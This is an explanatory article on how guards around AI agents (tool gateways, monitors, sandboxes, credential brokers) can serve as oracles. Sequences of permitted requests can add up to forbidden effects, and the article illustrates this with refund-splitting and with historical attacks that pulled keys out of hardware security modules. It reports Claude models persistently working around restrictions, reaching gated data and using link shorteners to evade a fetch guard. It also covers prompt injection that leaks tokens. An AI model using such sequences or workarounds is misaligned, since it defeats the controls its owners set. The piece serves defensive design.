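# Guarded tool gateways as oracles for the AI agents they restrict

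## AI agents and the guards placed around them

An AI agent is a language model that acts by sending requests to software tools and reading the results. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which can only produce text for a person to read, an agent can search a company's files, run code, send an email or move money. It often takes many such steps before anyone looks at the outcome. Companies that deploy agents therefore place guards between them and the systems they can reach. A guard is any component that stands between an agent and an effect in order to limit the agent, and the outcome it is meant to prevent is the withheld effect.

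Operating systems and banks' cryptographic hardware used guards long before AI agents existed. These guards are components that take requests from less trusted programs and grant some of them. A guard has to answer requests for work to continue, but occasionally its permitted answers combine to produce the effect its owner installed it to prevent. A guard in that position is an oracle, in a sense that comes from cryptography.

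### One request, there and back

An imaginary online shop uses a customer support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The agent's refund requests go through a gateway, which forwards requests for $100 or less to the shop's payment provider. It refuses larger requests and returns a message that an employee must approve the refund. The withheld effect is refunding more than $100 on a single order without an employee's approval. The gateway checks each request separately and keeps no running total.

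A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The model receives this message with the shop's instructions and a list of tools, and it produces structured text that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. No money moves until a separate program, usually called the harness, reads that text and carries out the request. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), an article about the company's service for running agents, describes the harness's work as a loop in which it gets the next step from the model, runs the tool, returns the result to the model and starts over.

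A monitor is a program, a model or a person that inspects an agent's actions and approves, refuses or reports them. It may check a request before the harness runs the tool. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor from the company's own testing, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. The shop's monitor might hold back a refund when the complaint doesn't match the order. It is harder to list what a monitor denies than what the other guards deny, because a monitor usually looks for actions that seem wrong in context and doesn't work from a fixed list.

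The request then reaches the tool gateway, a service that allows, alters or refuses the agent's tool requests. The gateway checks that the agent may use the refund tool and compares 60 with 100. It refuses the kinds and sizes of request that the shop ruled out in advance.

The payment provider accepts only requests that carry the shop's secret key. A credential broker holds such keys or passwords and uses them on the agent's behalf, or issues short-lived substitutes, so that the agent never has the key itself and cannot copy, reuse or leak it. In the service that Anthropic describes, keys are stored in a separate vault, and a proxy fetches and decrypts them only on demand. A broker controls who holds the key rather than which requests go out, which is the gateway's job, but one program can do both.

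The provider refunds the $60 and sends a confirmation back along the same path. The gateway may strip out card details before the harness adds the rest to the conversation. The model then reads the confirmation and writes to the customer. A refusal comes back the same way. If the kettle had cost $140, the model would have read the gateway's message and taken it into account in its next request.

The sandbox is separate from this route. If an agent has to work out partial refunds from a spreadsheet of 300 orders, it might write a small program to do it. That program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks its access to the rest of the machine and to most or all of the internet. What is inside the sandbox affects the other guards. Anthropic notes that harnesses often run in the same container as the files the agent works on, which puts the agent's code beside the credentials.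 The company's own service runs the harness outside the sandbox and connects the two through a log of every model call, tool call and result.

### Deciding and enforcing

A guard decides whether a request may go ahead and enforces that decision. These two jobs are easy to confuse because a single program often does both.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. Its first worked example is a computer whose users share one memory. A privileged program, the supervisor, decides which range of memory each user's program may use and writes the lowest permitted address and the length of the range into a hardware register. The supervisor makes this decision only occasionally, but hardware on the path to memory enforces it by checking every address against those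 two numbers. The hardware needs no information about users or the reasons for the limits.

In the shop, the $100 rule is the decision. It is enforced because the agent can reach the payment provider only through the gateway. The agent has no key, and the sandbox has no connection to the provider. The decision and its enforcement can fail separately. If someone leaves a copy of the key in the sandbox, the rule is still correct but no longer enforced. The gateway can also reliably enforce the wrong rule, for example if an employee types $1,000 where the policy calls for $100.

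Monitors differ in whether they enforce their judgements. A monitor that writes reports for a person to read the next morning only makes judgements. The classifier that Anthropic describes also enforces them, since it acts before the tool call runs.

### The classical demands on a guard

The standard requirements for a guard come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the conclusions of an expert panel for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The mechanism that checks access has to meet three conditions: every request passes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to check thoroughly.

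Saltzer and Schroeder called the first condition complete mediation. It covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a dependable way of identifying where each request came from. They were also wary of guards that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed since. If the shop's fraud team takes over an order at noon, a gateway that still relies on a check from nine o'clock will let the agent keep refunding it.

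The Air Force panel worried most about tampering. A user who can run programs on a machine can try to rewrite its controls, and Anderson judged that the commercial systems of the day could not withstand this because their designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident. The shared-memory computer shows one way to prevent it. The register that separates users from one another accepts new values only while a particular bit in the processor is on. A user's program can turn that bit on only through an instruction that hands control to the supervisor at the same moment, so the program cannot change the register on its own.

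Anderson also held that a system is unlikely to become secure by retrofit if its designers did not build security in from the start. This is a concern for AI agents, whose guards are often added to existing databases and payment systems. The panel had in mind controls that share a machine with the hostile user, so the objection applies more strongly to a sandbox, where the agent's code may run on the same hardware as the software that confines it, than to a gateway that runs elsewhere and that the agent can reach only by sending messages.

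Smallness matters because testing alone can't show that a guard is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that design errors that open an unwanted path don't show up in normal use, because normal use rarely includes improper requests. Somebody has to read the code line by line, which is feasible only for a small and simple program. Hiring people to break in can't replace this inspection. Every known "tiger team" hired to do so had succeeded by 1972, and Anderson observed that a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. A guard that only compares an amount with $100 is easily small enough to inspect, but a monitor that is itself a large language model isn't, since nobody can read through its billions of numerical weights and certify them free of mistakes. Such monitors may still be worth using, but they need a different kind of evidence.

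Saltzer and Schroeder added to these conditions the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The support agent needs to read the orders of the customer it is serving and to issue small refunds, but it does not need other customers' addresses or the provider's key. Least privilege cannot remove privileges that the job requires, so an agent that issues refunds must still be able to send money out of the company.

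They also advised writing access rules as permissions instead of prohibitions, and their reason applies directly to a sandbox's network settings. An error in a list of allowed sites tends to block something legitimate, so people notice it quickly, whereas an error in a list of forbidden sites lets traffic through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings and did not claim that following them makes a design secure. An important gap for agents is that the principles mostly concern whether a guard applies its rule faithfully to each request and how much any one request can do. A gateway could sit on the only route, resist all tampering and have only twenty lines of code, and its rule could still let the withheld effect through over several requests. The 1975 paper briefly mentions a related problem, in which someone may be able to work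 out an individual entry in a salary file from the statistics it releases, but leaves the subject to other research.

### Misled agents and persistent agents

How much a guard has to withstand depends on where the unwanted requests come from. Most published cases fit one of two threat models, which differ in whether anyone is attacking the agent.

In the first, an outsider misleads the agent by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it follows someone else's instructions. This can work because the shop's instructions, the customer's message and the contents of an attached file all reach the model as text, and the model can't always tell an instruction it should follow from words it should only read. A dishonest customer could plant instructions in an attachment. The agent's owner has done nothing wrong in this case, and the agent may behave well on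 every other ticket. Credentials are an obvious target. Anthropic warns that when keys share a container with the agent's code, injected text can lead the model to read its own environment and leak a token.

In the second threat model, nobody misleads the agent, but it pursues a withheld effect, meaning that it keeps issuing requests that lead towards an outcome the guard exists to prevent. The agent need not be malicious, since its task alone can be enough to produce this behaviour. Suppose the shop owes a customer $240 and the agent's instructions are to resolve complaints. The gateway refuses the refund and no employee is available, so the complaint is still open.

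Such behaviour has occurred in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites and servers. Most of the reported behaviours were forms of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to a passage quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In some cases the model reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. In others it used link-shortening services to get around a guard in its own web-fetching tool, which limited what the tool could do.

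Anthropic rated the real-world impact of these cases as minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts the company reviewed. The cases therefore show that agents sometimes work around restrictions with no attacker involved, but we can't estimate from them how often this happens.

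The defences against the two threats overlap only in part. A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions helps against prompt injection but not against a persistent agent, which acts without them. The flow of information also differs. An attacker who hides text in a file writes it in advance and may never see how the guard responded, whereas the agent reads every reply and can use it to shape its next request for as long as the task runs. The Air Force panel made a similar distinction half a century ago, when Anderson separated penetration from outside, which locked buildings and protected communication lines could counter, from the malicious user who already had legitimate access to the machine.

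A limit that works well against honest error may therefore do little to stop a misled or persistent agent. Saltzer and Schroeder reserved the word "protection" for controls that hold against a determined user, and they thought it a mistake to say that features that only prevent slips provide any security. The shop's $100 limit will catch a misplaced decimal point. Whether it also stops either kind of agent depends on what the agent can achieve through a series of requests, each under $100.

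## What makes a guard an oracle

### The cryptographer's oracle

Cryptographers use the word "oracle" for a box that answers queries using a secret key without revealing it. In a digital signature scheme, for example, a signer computes a number from a document and a secret key. Anyone can check the number with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key should be able to produce it. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) set out how much access a forger might have to the signer. Their most powerful forger uses the signer as an oracle by submitting documents of its choice, reading the signatures and using them to choose the next document. They considered this a natural threat because a notary public has to sign more or less any document on demand.

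The forger collects many genuine signatures this way, but none of them counts as a forgery, which is a valid signature on a document the signer never signed. Bellare and Rogaway's lecture notes *Digital signatures* formalize this as a test. The adversary may query the signing oracle up to *q* times and must then output a document with a valid signature. It succeeds only if it never queried the oracle on that document.

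The plain form of RSA, a widely used signature method, fails this test after two queries. Its documents are numbers, and the signature on a product equals the product of the signatures. In a toy version, the signer raises a number to a secret power, 7, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The signature on 4 is 16, and on 5 it is 14. An adversary multiplies 16 by 14 to get 224, which leaves a remainder of 26. That is the valid signature on 20, although the signer never signed 20 or revealed the secret power. To prevent this, practical schemes first put each document through a hash function, which scrambles it so that multiplying two signatures no longer gives the signature on the product. Bellare and Rogaway caution that blocking the known attacks does not rule out others.

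### The definition

**A guard is an oracle for a withheld effect if some finite sequence of permitted requests, combined with the agent's own computation, produces that effect.** For the RSA signer, the withheld effect is a valid signature on a document it never signed, the sequence is two signing requests, and the computation is one multiplication.

The definition has to include the agent's own computation because the signer's two answers are harmless until someone multiplies them. An agent can also run code on the replies it receives or use one reply to choose its next request. The definition says "some" because it concerns what the guard's rules make possible, so a guard can be an oracle for years before any agent finds the sequence.

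Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) posed a question of the same form in *Protection in Operating Systems*. They modelled a computer's protection as a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each file, and a list of rights in each cell. A command changes the table if the required rights are already in it. For example, the owner of a file can give another program the right to read it. A situation is safe if no series of commands lets a program gain a particular right that it should not have. They also studied whether an algorithm can decide if a situation is safe. However, an oracle need not change anyone's rights, and the shop's agent has the same entry in such a table when it sends its three-hundredth refund request as it had before the first.

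### Permission and authority

*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes permission from authority, which helps describe what the agent has gained. A permission lets a program act on something it can reach directly. Authority covers all the effects a program can cause, including those through permitted interactions with other programs.

In their example, a program called Alice may read a file and a program called Bob may not, but the two may exchange messages. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission, and neither program has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions, since Bob would not have it if Alice's code never forwarded the text.

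The shop's gateway is in Alice's position. It can make the payment provider refund any amount, while the agent can only send requests to the gateway. The agent's permission covers requests of up to $100, and its authority covers everything the gateway will do in response to any series of those requests. The gateway is an oracle if the agent has no permission to cause the withheld effect directly but has the authority to cause it through the gateway.

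Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege calls for the least permission or the least authority, and thought the difference enormous. If the shop lowers its limit from $100 to $50, it halves the largest refund the agent may request, but the agent can still refund as much in total by sending twice as many requests. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but has the authority to approve somebody else's access to it. A review that checks the agent's permissions one at a time can miss such authority.

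The same distinction explains why guards can work. Someone who knows only the permissions has to assume that Alice might forward the file, but reading Alice's code may rule that out. Miller and Shapiro stressed that programmers had long used small, trusted programs to limit what larger, untrusted ones could do. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it might eventually do.

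### A limit on each request and a limit on the total

Because the shop's gateway keeps no running total, an agent that sends 300 requests for $100 each can refund $30,000, even though the gateway applies its rule correctly every time. At one request every two seconds, this takes ten minutes. In general, *n* requests with a limit of *c* dollars each can move up to *n* × *c* dollars, so a limit on each request does not limit the total unless something also limits *n*.

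The shop's policy limits refunds to $100 per order, so whether the agent has caused the withheld effect depends on where the money goes. If the 300 refunds go to 300 different orders, the agent has stayed within the policy, although the owner may wish it had been stricter. If they all go to one large order, the agent breaks the policy with its second request. The customer owed $240 needs only three refunds, of $100, $100 and $40.

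Limits of this form appear in the documentation of real products. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which describes the rules for a tool gateway from Amazon's cloud business, includes a rule that lets one named user issue refunds of less than $500. The result depends only on who sends the request, the tool and gateway involved, and the details sent with the request. Another AWS page has a similar rule with a $1,000 ceiling. Both examples are meant to teach the rule language, so they do not show that AWS's customers rely on such a limit alone. But a rule that checks only the amount in the current request cannot take earlier refunds into account.

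A much older device, the machine that sells prepaid electricity, limits the total it sells. Bond and Ross Anderson (not the Anderson who wrote the Air Force study) describe it in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (2001). The machine issues an encrypted instruction that makes a customer's meter supply a certain amount of energy. Because suppliers place these machines with student unions and village stores, where someone might steal or misuse them, each one contains a tamper-resistant processor that holds the meters' keys and a value counter. Once the machine has sold a set amount of electricity, it stops until it receives an encrypted message to reload the counter, which the distributor typically issues after the operator has paid. If someone tampers with the counter, the processor should erase the keys, which makes the machine useless.

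Suppose the shop adds a counter to its gateway and loads it with $2,000. The gateway now forwards 20 refunds of $100 and refuses the twenty-first until an employee reloads the counter. This caps the shop's loss, but the agent could still send all $2,000 to one order, so the gateway remains an oracle for the effect that the shop's policy withholds. To prevent that effect, the gateway needs to keep a separate total for each order.

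Counting requests is a looser substitute for a value counter. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) counts the calls it has allowed to each tool within a time window and refuses any above a ceiling. With a ceiling of 20 refunds a day, the agent could move $2,000 today and another $2,000 tomorrow, whereas an empty value counter stays empty until somebody reloads it.

Some tools for AI agents already keep running totals. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, point to cumulative cost budgets in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Omnigent. They also show how a guard with a correct total can still allow overspending. Suppose a team has spent 9 credits of a 10-credit daily limit when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. If the guard checks both requests before it records either transfer, it approves both and the team spends 11. The guard has to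 check and update the total as a single step, for instance by reserving the credit before the transfer. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a similar failure in which an agent with approval to buy one item passes the job to two others, and each can then buy one. A single allowance shared by the two agents would prevent this, but a separate counter for each would not.

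Some withheld effects do not accumulate like money. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then requests approval to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless by itself because the tool and the recipient are acceptable. A guard has to know what went into the file to recognise the problem.

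Hossain and colleagues tested how people judge such requests. Volunteers who saw only the exact details of the pending action approved 52 of 120 unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 39 of 120. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each group had 20 people. A third of the unsafe requests were also recognisable as unsafe without the history. The second group still approved nearly a third of all the unsafe requests, so having the relevant history doesn't ensure that a reviewer will put it together correctly.

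*Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a shorter example, in which an agent reads a confidential document and then sends an external message. It may have permission for each action even though the combination is forbidden. Training the model to resist planted instructions may make this sequence less likely, but the permissions still allow it.

### Degrees of an oracle

Goldwasser and colleagues ranked the ways a signature scheme can fail. The worst is that the enemy computes the secret key. The mildest is that the enemy forges a signature on a document it could not choose, which may be only a minor nuisance because the document may be nonsense. Guards also differ in how much of a withheld effect an agent can obtain through them and how many requests it needs to do so.

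Suppose the agent may check whether a customer's store credit is above a given figure, but the shop's policy is to withhold the exact balance. If balances are whole dollars from 0 to 1,023, there are 1,024 possibilities. Each well-chosen query halves those that remain, so the agent can find the balance in ten queries, and the guard is an oracle for the full effect. If the guard answers only four queries about each customer, the agent can still narrow the balance to 64 possible values. That is part of the effect, and the shop has to decide whether its policy also covers this partial information.

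The number of requests an agent needs can matter a great deal in practice. Bellare and Rogaway count an adversary's queries separately from its computing time because they expect getting a signature from the legitimate signer to be harder than doing a calculation alone. Requests to a guard also take time and can leave log entries, which gives people a chance to notice. If the guard answers 100 requests a day, an agent needs almost 55 years to achieve an effect that takes two million requests, but the limit doesn't prevent an effect that takes only two.

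### Hard cases

An agent can cause a withheld effect without using the guard as an oracle, and some requests that look like misuse are what the owner intended. The table applies the definition to six cases in the shop.

| Case | Example | Is the guard an oracle? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The agent refunds $60 for a cracked kettle. | No | The shop's policy allows this effect. |
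| Theft of the secret | The agent finds a copy of the provider's key in its sandbox. | No | The agent obtains the key without any answer from the guard. |
| A route around the guard | An old refund tool still connects directly to the provider. | No | The requests never reach the guard. |
| A software flaw in the guard | The gateway's code misreads $1,000 as $10 and forwards the request. | No | The rule forbids the request, but the code fails to apply it. |
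| A confused deputy | The agent requests another customer's address, and the broker fetches it with its own access to all orders. | Yes, if the policy withholds the address | The broker permits a request that it should have judged by the agent's rights. |
| An answer that merely informs | A refusal reveals that the limit is $100. | Only if the policy withholds that information | Learning a fact can itself be a withheld effect. |

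If someone steals the key through the guard's permitted answers, the guard is an oracle for the key. Some of the security modules that banks use have been oracles in this way.

An oracle and a software flaw need different repairs. A programmer can fix the misread amount by making the code match the rule. In the case of the 300 refunds, the code already matches the rule, so the shop has to change the rule itself. Miller and Shapiro made a similar point about ordinary operating systems, which let a game of Solitaire scan its user's email. The weaknesses that attackers exploit there are "not bugs in the usual sense", since each system works as its designers specified. Bond and Anderson observed that research on the command sets of security devices had mostly tried to avoid programming errors or check programs against their specifications, and had neglected the design of the commands.

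It is sometimes hard to tell which repair a guard needs, because its written rule and its code can differ on what is permitted. They differ slightly in the AWS example, where the requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less" but the code allows only amounts below $500, an error on the safe side. If nobody has written down a rule apart from the code, there is nothing to compare the code with, and whatever it lets through has to count as permitted.

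Oracles and confused deputies overlap, but neither group contains the other. A gateway that forwards 300 refunds after checking each request against the agent's own limit isn't a confused deputy, because it applies the correct party's rights. The compiler that overwrote a billing file in Norm Hardy's account was a confused deputy but not a guard.

### Is every useful service an oracle?

One objection to the definition is that it covers too much. If an oracle were simply a service that does, on request, something its users can't do themselves, every useful service would be one. An email server would count because it sends messages for programs that have no mail system of their own, just as the shop's gateway refunds money for an agent that has no key.

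The definition avoids this because it applies only to effects that a stated policy withholds. In simplified form, Zhou and Zhang's requirement relates two sets: *E*, all histories that the guard's rules make possible, and *P*, all histories that the policy allows. The guard preserves the policy if every possible history is also allowed (*E* ⊆ *P*). It may block more than the policy requires, though this prevents some useful work. The guard is an oracle if a sequence of permitted requests leads to a history that is in *E* but not in *P*. Two $100 refunds form such a history if they are on the same order, but not if they are on different orders. *Analysis of Security APIs FAQ* sets a similar standard for the interfaces of trusted devices, which should preserve certain security properties whatever sequence of commands they receive.

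This answer depends on someone stating the policy well. If the shop's policy were only that no single request may exceed $100, the gateway would satisfy it automatically, and 300 refunds on one order would break no rule. A useful policy must therefore describe outcomes, not just individual requests. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to refund the person who sent its user money last week. A list of permitted tools would have to include the one that sends money, which would allow the agent to pay anyone any amount. A policy that covers the whole sequence can require the agent to look up last week's transactions before paying, and to pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

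The objection is correct for some policies. Suppose the shop wants to refuse refunds to customers who lie about a cracked kettle. The gateway receives the same $60 request whether the customer is honest or not, so if it pays honest claims it will also pay dishonest ones, and keeping a running total doesn't help distinguish them. The shop can have an employee examine the kettles, or accept some fraud and limit the amount, as electricity suppliers did with the vending machines they placed in village stores.

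## Hardware security modules that gave up the keys they protected

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without revealing them. Between 2001 and 2005, researchers published several sequences of permitted commands that made these modules reveal the keys or PINs they protected. These attacks have the most detailed public record of any family of oracles. Much of the work relied on the manufacturers' manuals, so the record covers the commands and why they failed in combination.

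### Keeping PINs from the banks' own staff

A cash machine network has to check PINs, so some computer at the bank must be able to work out the correct one. In a method that IBM introduced in 1977, the bank calculates a PIN by encrypting the customer's account number with a secret key called the PIN key. Ross Anderson's April 2000 talk *The Correctness of Crypto Transaction Sets* gives an example in which encrypting the account number 8807012345691715 produces a string that begins A2CE. The bank replaces the letters with digits according to a fixed table and gets 0224, the customer's original PIN. If the customer prefers 6789, the bank records the difference, 6565, and adds it to the original PIN whenever it checks the customer's PIN.

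Anyone who obtains the PIN key can calculate every customer's original PIN. Bond and Anderson explain that access controls on the bank's main computer seemed insufficient because many programmers and operators could still get at the key. So manufacturers put the keys in a separate device whose memory lost power if anyone opened the case.

Visa had another reason to promote these devices, because it wanted customers of one member bank to be able to withdraw cash from another's machines, which meant that PINs would pass through other banks' computers. Its policy was that no single employee of any bank in the network should learn any customer's PIN. An employee who learned one could forge a card. If employees could learn PINs, a dishonest customer could also withdraw money, deny it and blame an unknown insider.

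The module is the guard, and it is meant to keep any single employee from learning a PIN or a key that reveals it. The caller is a program on the bank's main computer, or a programmer who controls it. Ross Anderson advised designers to assume that this computer "belongs to the enemy, even if only from time to time".

The Visa Security Module, designed in the early 1980s and widely copied, had too little memory for all the keys a bank needed. It kept a few master keys inside and used them to encrypt the others, which the bank stored on its main computer. A programmer could not read these encrypted keys but could copy them and choose which to send with a command. The module had nine types of key and used different master keys to distinguish them, so a command would accept only keys of the right type.

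### A key share combined with itself

Each cash machine shared a secret key, called the terminal master key, with its bank. This key protected other keys that the bank sent to the machine. Two people each carried a share of the master key to the machine and typed it in, so that neither could work out the key from one share. The machine combined the shares by exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, shares of 1011 and 0110 would give the key 1101.

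The bank's module had to build the same key. One command generated a share, printed it for the carrier and returned an encrypted copy to the main computer. Another command took two encrypted shares, combined them by XOR and returned the encrypted result. Bond and Anderson pointed out that a programmer could send the same share twice. Any number combined with itself by XOR gives zero, so the module returned an encrypted zero as a valid terminal master key, and the programmer knew the key's value without having seen the share.

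The module also had a command that encrypted the PIN key under a terminal master key, so that a cash machine could check PINs while offline. If the programmer chose the key of zeros as the terminal master key, the module returned the PIN key encrypted under a key the programmer knew. The programmer could then decrypt it on another computer and calculate any customer's PIN.

Every key that reached the main computer was encrypted, as the design required, but the encryption gave no protection in the last step because the caller knew the encrypting key. *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets* (Bond, 2001) gives a design rule that would prevent this by excluding from the module's key hierarchy any key whose value a caller knows or has chosen.

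*Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) says the flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade. The manuals made it hard to find. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Advanced Cryptographic Engineering* (2020), the manuals identified the keys involved only by the numbers of the master keys that encrypted them and didn't explain what each type of key was for.

### One key type with two uses

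A second sequence on the same module, which did not need a key of zeros, worked because terminal master keys and PIN keys had the same type. A terminal master key protects other keys on their way to a cash machine, while a PIN key turns account numbers into PINs.

The bank also used communications keys to authenticate its messages to cash machines. The designers considered these less sensitive, so one command let a programmer enter a communications key of any chosen value. Another re-encrypted a communications key under a terminal master key, ready to send to a machine. Bond and Anderson combined the two commands as follows:

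1. The programmer enters a customer's account number as if it were a communications key. The module returns it in encrypted form.
2. The programmer asks the module to re-encrypt this supposed communications key under a terminal master key, but supplies the encrypted PIN key instead. The module accepts the PIN key because it has the same type.
3. The module returns the account number encrypted under the PIN key, which is how the bank calculates a PIN.

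For the account in the talk's example, the answer would begin A2CE, which the fixed table converts to 0224. The PIN key stays secret, and the programmer has almost nothing to compute. Bond thought the flaw was hard to spot because people expect encryption to make a value safe to release, but here the encrypted value was the secret. Bond and Anderson found the flaw by writing a program that mapped how the commands converted keys and data from one type to another.

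If PIN keys had their own type, the module would refuse the second request. Bond's design rules call for explicit types and warn against a type that covers different levels of the key hierarchy. A broad type also makes losing one key more serious. The Visa module would encrypt one terminal master key under another, so a programmer who knew one could obtain all the rest. Bond and Anderson preferred the Prism module, used in electricity metering, which tied each key to the specific key above it. A leaked key then exposed only the keys directly below it, but the module's limited number of internal registers made this approach hard to scale.

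### PKCS #11 and keys marked sensitive

The Visa module served one industry, but similar problems appeared in PKCS #11, a general standard originally published by RSA Security. It defines a common set of commands for cryptographic devices from different manufacturers. A key labeled "sensitive" must not leave the device in plaintext, and one labeled "unextractable" must not leave it even in encrypted form.

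The standard's designers recognised that a rogue program might steal a user's password or insert commands into the user's session. They claimed that such attacks could not compromise sensitive keys, because "a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive". In *On the Security of PKCS #11*, Clulow (2003) tested whether this claim held for the standard's commands.

The standard lets a device's owner decide separately whether a key may encrypt, decrypt, sign, verify, wrap or unwrap. To wrap a key is to encrypt it with another key so that it can leave the device safely. Clulow showed that if a key may both wrap and decrypt, a caller can use it to extract a sensitive key in two commands. The caller first wraps the sensitive key, then asks the device to decrypt the result with the same wrapping key, as if it were ordinary data. The device decrypts it as designed and returns the sensitive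 key in plaintext.

Whether this sequence contradicts the standard's security claim depends on how the claim is read. The sequence works only on keys that the device may export, so it cannot reach an unextractable key. Clulow took the claim to cover only keys labelled both sensitive and unextractable, and so concluded that the sequence did not contradict it. But version 2.10 of RSA Security's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard* rules out revealing the protected parts of a secret key in plaintext if the key is sensitive *or* unextractable. On that wording, a sensitive but exportable key should also be safe, but the two commands expose it. The sensitive label prevents a caller from reading the key directly, but the caller can still get it through a wrapping key with conflicting permissions.

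Clulow also reported findings that contradicted his narrower reading of the claim. One attack used a command that XORs data chosen by the caller onto an existing key. A caller could make 65,536 variants of a secret key, each differing from it in a known way, then search for all of them at once. Finding any one would reveal the original. For a key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the usual cipher in banking at the time, this cut the expected search to about 550 billion trials (2<sup>39</sup>). Clulow cited a machine built around a $1,000 circuit board that had completed a search of this size in 22 hours.

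A manufacturer can partly fix the conflict between wrapping and decrypting by preventing any key from doing both. But a wrapped key doesn't record its permitted uses, so a caller could import the same key twice, once for wrapping and once for decrypting. Clulow therefore called for a new format that cryptographically binds the permitted uses to the wrapped key, and accepted that devices using it might no longer work with older ones. He also doubted that the XOR command belonged in the standard.

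Agreement on a new format has been difficult. The *Revised wrapped key attributes proposal* from OASIS, which now maintains the standard, offered a common way to attach such information to a wrapped key. It left manufacturers to decide which information was essential, because agreeing on a policy "would require too much work". Stanley-Oakes, in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*, notes that authenticating this information is not standard and restricts the commands instead. Entrust, a manufacturer, documents another defence, a pair of labels that stop anyone from using an untrusted key to wrap a protected key and take it out of the module. OASIS (2026) put version 3.2 of the standard out for public review until May 2026.

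### The IBM 4758

Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering* records that the IBM 4758 was the first commercial product to earn the US government's highest rating for tamper resistance. But the rating covered only the hardware. Anderson and colleagues point out that the software IBM supplied to almost all customers had serious flaws in its commands. Someone who could send commands to the module could therefore get keys out without opening it.

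IBM's designers had dealt with the shortage of key types by giving each key a label describing its type and letting application designers define new types. The weakness was in how the module attached the labels. A key from another bank arrived encrypted under a transport key, and the module XORed the label with the transport key before decrypting. Staff also assembled the transport key from shares combined by XOR. Bond showed that a change to one of the shares could therefore cancel a change to the label.

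Suppose the transport key is *K* and the arriving key has the label *old*. The sender has encrypted it under *K* ⊕ *old*, where ⊕ stands for XOR. A dishonest employee who holds one share can alter it so that the module stores *K* ⊕ *old* ⊕ *new* instead of *K*. If the employee then claims that the arriving key has the label *new*, the module computes

(*K* ⊕ *old* ⊕ *new*) ⊕ *new* = *K* ⊕ *old*

and decrypts the key correctly, but files it under the wrong type. In this way a PIN key could enter the module as an ordinary data key, and commands for encrypting data would then calculate PINs. The employee never needs to know *K*.

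IBM described this conversion in its manual as a feature for importing keys from older products with simpler types. It responded to Bond's finding by advising banks to stop employees from obtaining the related keys the attack needed. Bond accepted that a well-configured module could avoid the attack, but noted that IBM did not explain in the manual what procedures banks should follow. As a longer-term fix, he proposed attaching labels by a one-way method, so that nobody could calculate how to change one type into another.

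Compatibility with older products weakened the module in another way. Banks were replacing DES, whose 56-bit keys had become too short, with triple DES, which used two such keys as the halves of a 112-bit key. If the halves are equal, triple DES gives the same result as DES, which helped new equipment work with old. The 4758 recorded whether each half was a left or a right half, but not which key it belonged to, so a caller could swap halves between keys and search for each half separately. Two searches of 2<sup>56</sup> keys take 2<sup>57</sup> trials, compared with 2<sup>112</sup> for the whole key. Binding the halves together prevents this attack because a caller can no longer replace one of them.

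### Two commands added for chip cards

*A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) examines two commands that IBM had recently added, one for sending keys to customers' chip cards in encrypted messages and one for sending PINs the same way. Message formats varied by card manufacturer, so the caller supplied a template of up to 4,096 bytes and specified where the module should insert the secret. The module then encrypted the whole message under a type of key reserved for this purpose.

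This arrangement gave the caller control over almost all of the message. The cipher worked on blocks of eight bytes, so the caller could put the inserted secret in the last block and discard that block, leaving text of the caller's choice correctly encrypted under a key the caller did not have. This is an encryption oracle, in the note's terms. A caller could use it to prepare a message that put a known key on a card, and the card could not distinguish that message from a genuine one.

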